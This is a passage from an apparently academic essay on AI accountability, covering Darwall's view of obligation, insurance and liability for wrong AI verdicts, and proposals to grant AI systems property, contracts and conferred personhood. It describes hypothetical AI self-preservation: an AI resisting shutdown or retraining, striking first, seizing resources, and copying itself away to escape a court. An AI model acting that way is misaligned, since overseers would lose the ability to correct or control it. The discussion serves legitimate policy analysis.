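Gauthier's reply was a proviso adapted from Locke, which forbids improving one's position by making someone else's worse. A strong party that accepts it cannot seize what it wants and then start bargaining. But Gauthier's reason for accepting the proviso was that people will not willingly keep to a bargain that began with coercion. That reason matters only to someone who needs their willing cooperation. A more practical reply is that strength rarely lasts and weak parties can combine. This has often been true of people, but it would be risky to assume it of a machine much more capable than anyone it deals with.

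Philosophers have to persuade a strong and selfish person with arguments, but developers can try to train a machine to respect others however much it would gain by not doing so. The games provide very little evidence about whether a machine trained this way would still respect others once it no longer needed anyone.

### To whom an obligation is due

If everyone agreed that returning the trimmer would be best, the neighbour would have a reason to return it, but that would not explain why the woman in particular may complain if he keeps it. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that we owe an obligation to someone with the authority to demand that we meet it. The woman can demand her trimmer back without persuading the neighbour that the world would be better if she had it, and she can resent a refusal or forgive him. Darwall thinks this makes sense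 only if the neighbour can recognise her authority and hold himself to the demand.

Suppose the woman tells the model that it overlooked a message in which she asked for the trimmer back. The model apologises and changes its verdict. Its answer has the form Darwall describes, but it might have apologised just as readily if she had invented the message. An accountable decision-maker would have to distinguish a justified complaint from pressure. On Darwall's view, it would also have to accept a justified complaint because she was entitled to make it.

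Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, tries to make this kind of accountability testable. He argues that a system can be responsible only if it has commitments, which include being ready to accept criticism and do better. Having a commitment takes more than correct behaviour, but it doesn't require behaving correctly every time, since we blame people precisely when they break a rule they are committed to. He proposes, as a sign of commitment, that a system keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. For example, a judge committed to fairness whose time for a case was suddenly cut from an hour to ten minutes would still hear both sides and would skip something less important.

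That would be a useful test, and it does not require reading the system's beliefs from its internal workings. It may not be sufficient, though Fleig-Goldstein claims it is. A chess program can divide its remaining time sensibly as the clock runs down, but nobody would resent it for losing. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the program is committed only to winning, and that moral blame requires a commitment to moral norms. But testers would still have to establish which norm a system is committed to, and a system committed only to seeming fair might also hear both sides first.

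Fleig-Goldstein also points out that a driver who escapes a speeding fine by pleading incompetence may lose his licence. Similarly, a company that excuses a wrong verdict by saying its model is not competent enough to blame gives everyone a good reason to stop using the model as a judge.

### Who can stand behind a machine's warranty

Blame would not give the woman her trimmer back. The reciprocity test requires a trader to cover losses it causes, so a tool-hire system that rents out a dangerous trimmer needs a backer who can pay for those losses. Many legal systems, by contrast, do not let people sue a judge over an honest mistake, and rely on appeals instead. A council that used a model to settle small disputes could do the same, provided that a person with real authority heard the appeals. If the council also wanted to promise compensation, four candidates could provide it.

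| Who answers | What they can do about errors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Correct the model for everyone who uses it | Did not see the dispute, and may exclude liability in its terms |
| The deployer, here the council | Choose suitable cases, check verdicts and offer an appeal | Cannot retrain the model, and may lack the money |
| An insurer | Charge more for risky systems or refuse to cover them | A single fault can lead to thousands of claims at once |
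| The system itself | Reconsider its verdict, if someone allows it to | Usually owns nothing |

Suppose the council's model handles 10,000 disputes a year and gets 2% of them wrong, at an average loss of £90. The losses total £18,000, or £1.80 per dispute, which an insurer could easily cover. But if an update raised the error rate to 20%, the losses would be £180,000. Insurers normally offset a bad year in one town with a good year in another, but every town using this model would have its bad year at the same time. An insurer would probably limit its cover or require tests before each update.

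The council, as the deployer, seems the best party for the woman to approach first, because she knows who it is and it chose to use a model for cases like hers. If the fault lies in the model, the council can then try to recover the money from the developer. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held a deployer responsible for its chatbot's mistake, ordering Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot on its website had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website.

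Developers will not always be liable to people like the woman. The European Union's revised rules on defective products, which apply from December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. Someone who lost money because of a wrong verdict would usually have to rely on a contract or another law.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

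The system itself could pay only if it owned something. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should eventually let some AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Their main reason is human safety rather than the welfare of the AI systems.

Salib and Goldstein describe the relationship between people and a capable AI with different goals as a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch the AI off or retrain it, so it has a reason to resist or strike first. People who expect this have a reason to act before it does. An AI that the law treats purely as property cannot secure anything by behaving well. If it can make enforceable contracts, the two sides can start with small exchanges that benefit both, and each then has future trade to lose. They think a right to humane treatment would achieve less,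 because people would have to give something up for little in return, so an AI would have less reason to expect people to respect that right.

The *CoopEval* results modestly support this argument. Contracts restored more cooperation than any other arrangement Tewolde and colleagues tried, so models can use them to escape a dilemma. But the game enforced every contract automatically, and the models could not rob the other players or rewrite the rules.

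A very powerful AI might be able to do both, which brings back the difficulty about strength. Salib and Goldstein reply that even an AI better than people at everything could gain from trade. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or repair 10 hedge trimmers, while a man can write one report or repair one trimmer. The machine gives up 10 reports for each repair it makes, while the man gives up only one, so both gain if the machine gives him five reports for a repair. This is a sound argument for preferring trade to no dealings at all, but it does not show that trade is better for the machine than taking the man's workshop and building another machine there.

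Property could also make conflict more dangerous, because a system could use its earnings to buy computing power or influence. Governments could tax or limit those holdings, as they do with companies, but only while governments were strong enough to enforce those rules. Who the owner would be is also unclear. If a thousand copies of one model are running and one signs a contract, courts or lawmakers have to decide whether the contract binds that copy, all thousand, or the model that later replaces them.

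Companies might also use such systems to avoid paying damages. If a developer gave a system £5,000 and its own legal identity, and the system caused £50,000 of damage, the victims could recover only a tenth of their losses. To prevent this, the law would have to require enough capital or insurance in advance, or make the developer pay the rest.

### Personhood as a status that a community confers

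Giving a system property or liabilities seems to require treating it as a person in some sense. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, a Google DeepMind paper, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no hidden fact about whether a machine is a person. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical purposes and can confer in parts. On this view, a machine could make contracts and face penalties without getting a vote, and without anyone first having to settle whether it was conscious.

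Leibo and colleagues use ships as their main precedent. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. Maritime law therefore lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the judgment. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harmed someone, a court could seize its money or stop its software. The system would need a stable address, such as an entry in a public register, so that people could find it and make claims against it.

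The comparison with ships is limited because a ship is valuable and cannot copy itself to another harbour, whereas a program might leave an empty account behind and continue elsewhere. Seizing the program's money would still compensate victims if the court acted in time, but it would deter the program only if the program was trying to keep the money. A registration rule would therefore have to bind the companies that rent out servers, since they can refuse to run a program that nobody has registered or insured.

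Slavery is as serious a problem for this view as for basing property on convention. If personhood is only what a community confers, slave societies made no mistake when they denied it to enslaved people. Leibo and colleagues treat a claim that something is a person as an emphatic demand that its rights and responsibilities take priority. They can say that abolitionists were right to make that demand, and that a society without slavery is better to live in. But they cannot say, as most of us believe, that enslaved people were persons all along and that the law failed to recognise it.

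Their view is more convincing for ships, companies and ownerless software than for beings that can suffer. A court can order an unowned trading system to pay for a dangerous hedge trimmer without deciding whether anything matters to the system. The order would settle who pays but would not show that the system could accept blame in Darwall's sense. If some systems turned out to be able to suffer, their claim not to be mistreated would not depend on whether anyone had found it useful to register them.
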